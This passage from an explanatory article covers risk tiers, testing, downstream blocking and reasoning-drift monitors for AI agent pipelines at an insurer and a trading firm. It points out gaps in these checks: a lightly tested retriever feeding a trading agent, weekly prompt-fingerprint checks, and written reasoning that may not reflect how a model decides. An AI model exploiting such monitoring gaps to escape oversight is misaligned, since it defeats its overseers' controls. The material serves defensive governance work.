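Narayanan and Nagaraj show that tools, which add at most 8 points, can't lift an agent out of Tier 3 without points from the other two attributes. They claim to prove more than this, that the number of tools alone can never raise an agent's tier, but an agent already close to a boundary can still cross it. For example, an agent with an impact of 10 and an autonomy of 4 has 24 points and belongs in Tier 2, and 25 read-only tools would add 5 points and move it to Tier 1. Seven of the ten agents that the study places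 in its top two tiers would drop a tier without their tool points.

Human approval lowers the score sharply. An agent whose every action needs approval has an autonomy of 1. Even with maximum impact and tool points, it would score 6 + 8 = 14 and fall into Tier 3. The formula applies this reduction whether or not the approval works. The insurer's refusals planner would get the same reduction whether the nurse had 300 cases a day to review or 10.

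### When an agent fails

The tiers determine how much testing an agent gets before it may run. In Tier 1, testers try prompt injection, test each tool with inputs at the limits of what it accepts, and collect at least 500 samples of the agent's written reasoning. In Tier 3, they check only the distribution of the agent's outputs and need just 50 samples of its reasoning.

A second mechanism uses the graph of agents. If an agent fails its tests, the software blocks every agent that depends on its output, directly or through other agents. An agent that passes its own tests is blocked only if an agent upstream of it has failed. A high score alone never blocks an agent, because otherwise the most important agents could never run.

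Narayanan and Nagaraj tried this on a simulated inventory of 17 agents with 15 links and made the trade execution agent fail. The rule blocked six others, two that use the failed agent's output directly and four further downstream. The remaining ten kept running, including the three other agents with Tier 1 ratings. That count of six follows from the rule and the links, so the simulation confirms that the program applies the rule correctly, but it provides no evidence about how often real agents fail or whether their tests would detect a failure.

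A third mechanism measures changes in the agents' reasoning while they run. Software turns each record of an agent's reasoning into a list of numbers, then averages the lists from testing and those from recent use separately. It calculates drift as 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two averages, so identical directions give 0. Drift above a threshold sends the agent to a human reviewer, and drift above 1.5 times the threshold blocks the agent and everything downstream.

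A team can easily set the threshold too low by calculating it from samples of the wrong size. Suppose the team compares 500 test samples with the last 100 real runs. The random variation in that comparison is proportional to 1/500 + 1/100, or 0.012. If the team sets the threshold by splitting the 500 test samples into halves, the variation is proportional to only 1/250 + 1/250, or 0.008. In the simulation, a threshold set this way flagged about 90% of healthy Tier 1 agents. Resampling with the real sizes, 500 and 100, fixed this.

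The monitor separated all seven failed or blocked agents from the ten healthy ones. This was an easy test, since the researchers used artificial data and added a large drift to only those seven. They also accept that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so a steady record doesn't prove the agent is working as before.

Blocking can do harm. If the document reader failed a test on a Friday evening, the rule would stop the fraud scorer and both planners. Urgent requests would wait undecided, which the insurer counts as refusing them. The insurer therefore needs a substitute that doesn't depend on the reader. For example, ordinary software could send the original documents to a nurse on call, or let treatment go ahead and leave the bill for later.

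### A retriever that feeds the trading agent

The inventory includes an internal data retriever with an impact of 2, an autonomy of 2 and two tool points. It scores 2.4 + 0.8 = 3.2, well within Tier 3. Suppose a developer connects it to the trade execution agent, so a wrong figure from the retriever could cause a wrong trade.

The retriever's tier doesn't change, because the formula doesn't account for the agents downstream. Even with an impact of 10, which the retriever's owner could now argue for because impact means the greatest harm from a wrong output, the score would be 0.6 × 10 × 2 + 0.8 = 12.8, below the 15.2 needed for Tier 2. Under severity inheritance, the retriever would have the same severity as the trade.

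Because of the new link, the blocking rule would stop the trading agent if the retriever failed its tests. But testers have to detect the failure first, and the retriever, as a Tier 3 agent, gets the lightest tests. The scheme would therefore protect the trading agent less well from faults in the retriever than from faults in components that are tested more thoroughly.

The simulation couldn't reveal this problem because every link in it runs from one agent to another in the same tier or a less strict one, and the retriever has nothing downstream.

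To fix this, the method would trace failure downstream through the graph, as Narayanan and Nagaraj propose, and pass the required level of testing upstream. Each agent would be tested at the strictest tier assigned to it or to anything it feeds, unless its owner can show that it has little influence. This would change no tiers on the simulated graph, but after the new connection it would move the retriever from Tier 3 to Tier 1.

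### Whether two raters would agree

All these requirements depend on ratings that people assign by judgement, and two careful assessors with the same facts can reach different ones. For example, after an employee began approving payments, the insurer's hidden-text flaw scored either 7.6 (high) or 5.3 (medium), depending on how the assessor counted the approval.

A company might hope a language model would grade more consistently. Rabanser and colleagues use an older model, GPT-4o, to grade errors in their study of 15 models on two sets of agent tasks. GPT-4o reads the record of each run and gives every error a severity from 0 to 10. The researchers then convert the scores into three weights.

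| Score | Label in the grader's instructions | Label in the calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5–3 | Low | Low | 0.25 |
| 3.5–5.5 | Medium | Low | 0.25 |
| 6–8 | High | Medium | 0.5 |
| 8.5–10 | Critical | High | 1.0 |

The grader's instructions and the calculation label severity differently. The instructions class the exposure of personal data as high, for example, but the calculation counts it as medium. The study's harm score is 1 minus the average weight of the worst violation in each run that broke a rule. If every such run exposed personal data and scored 7, the harm score would be 0.5. If the calculation had also counted that exposure as high, the weight would be 1.0 and the harm score 0. The finding that most violations were low to moderate in severity therefore depends partly on where the researchers set the cutoffs between severity levels.

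The grader also scores only what happened in one run. Its instructions are to weigh the actual impact against the theoretical worst case, and they place "wrong output" in the low band. If the insurer's reader turned I20.0 into I20.9, a grader following these instructions could reasonably call it a low-severity error, although the patient might die. Such a grader may help sort thousands of logged errors, but it shouldn't set the severity of a component, which is the raters' task. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that using a language model as a judge raises its own reliability concerns. They also leave the safety score out of their overall average, because an average can hide a rare catastrophe.

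A second, blind rating shows how much a result depends on who produced it. The insurer could organise one as follows:

1. Choose a second rater from outside the team that builds the component.
2. Give this person the map, the permissions and the severity thresholds, but not the first ratings or the reasons for them.
3. Have both raters write down, for each decision, the worst credible outcome and the route to it, and for each component, its influence and the checks they counted.
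4. Compare the two records before the raters talk to each other.
5. Keep the stricter rating until they have settled the difference.

The share of matching ratings can look better than it is. Suppose the two raters assess 40 pairs of components and decisions, and each calls 32 of them catastrophic and 8 critical. They agree on 28 catastrophic pairs and 4 critical ones, or 80%. But two people who assigned the same proportions at random would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

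κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The corrected figure will often be well below the raw agreement, here 0.80, in pipelines where nearly every component is rated catastrophic.

The reasons for a disagreement are more useful than the number. If the raters assumed different permissions, one of them can look up the actual permissions. If they read a threshold differently, the scale needs clearer wording, and they should recheck other ratings that used that threshold. If they disagree about what is credible, they can compare the routes they wrote down and look for the first step that one of them rejects.

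The disputed rating of the insurer's letters is a good candidate for this exercise. If a second rater rejects "negligible", the two shouldn't compromise on "marginal", because the insurer can check whether customers can lose something by reading a wrong letter.

### When to rate again

A rating describes the pipeline as it was when the raters studied it. Five kinds of event should prompt a review of the rating, and each affects a different part of the record.

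| Event | What to redo first | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| New tool or permission | The list of final decisions, then the severity of everything upstream | The payments planner gains the power to close claims |
| New model version or prompt | Fault injection and influence | The supplier updates the planner's model |
| New downstream user | The severity of the component and of everything that feeds it | Another team uses the reader's transcripts to set premiums |
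| Removed or weaker check | The risk level | The nurse's workload rises from 10 refusals a day to 300 |
| Incident or near miss | The worst credible outcome | A customer cancels an operation because of a wrong letter |

A new model version doesn't change the severity, but it can change everything the insurer measured, including how many wrong refusals the nurse catches. Changing the prompt can have the same effect, so Narayanan and Nagaraj treat it as a new version of the model. Their software stores a short fingerprint of each approved prompt and suspends an agent whose current prompt doesn't match. It checks a Tier 1 agent at every call but a Tier 3 agent only once a week, so the retriever that feeds the trading agent could run for days on an unapproved prompt.

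Suppliers may change a model without the customer deciding to. Narayanan and Nagaraj use software to check the supplier's current version every hour for Tier 1 and every week for Tier 3. If the version has changed, they suspend the agent until it passes its tests again. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* reports a warning from the law firm Polsinelli that suppliers can switch models or add agents under contracts that predate them. The firm recommends contract terms that require suppliers to give notice of material changes.

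A new downstream user is the easiest event to miss, because the component's own team doesn't have to do anything for it to happen. The team that maintains the reader may never hear that somebody now uses its transcripts to set premiums, a use that the insurer's convention rates as at least critical. In the inventory that Narayanan and Nagaraj describe, each agent's configuration lists the components the agent depends on, and software scans the configurations whenever one changes. The insurer could use the same scan to alert the owners of every component upstream of a new link.

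Tests after a change should cover more than the part that changed. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities require regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that what used to work still does. These must also cover, at the same level of rigour, neighbouring software that isn't separated from the safety function. Everything in a planner's context counts as a neighbour. If the insurer added a language guess to the refusals planner's context, it should repeat the tests on refusals, even though the guess has nothing to do with medicine.

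A rating should rise as soon as the risk increases, but fall only when evidence supports it. If the nurse resigns, the refusals planner returns to index 1 that day. The rating can fall again only after her successor passes the same test at the workload she will actually have.

Some changes produce no event. Rabanser and colleagues recommend retesting agents over time because databases, data formats and tools change around them. A hospital that redesigns its invoices won't tell the insurer's raters, so each rating also needs an expiry date. Ratings for components at index 1 should expire soonest.
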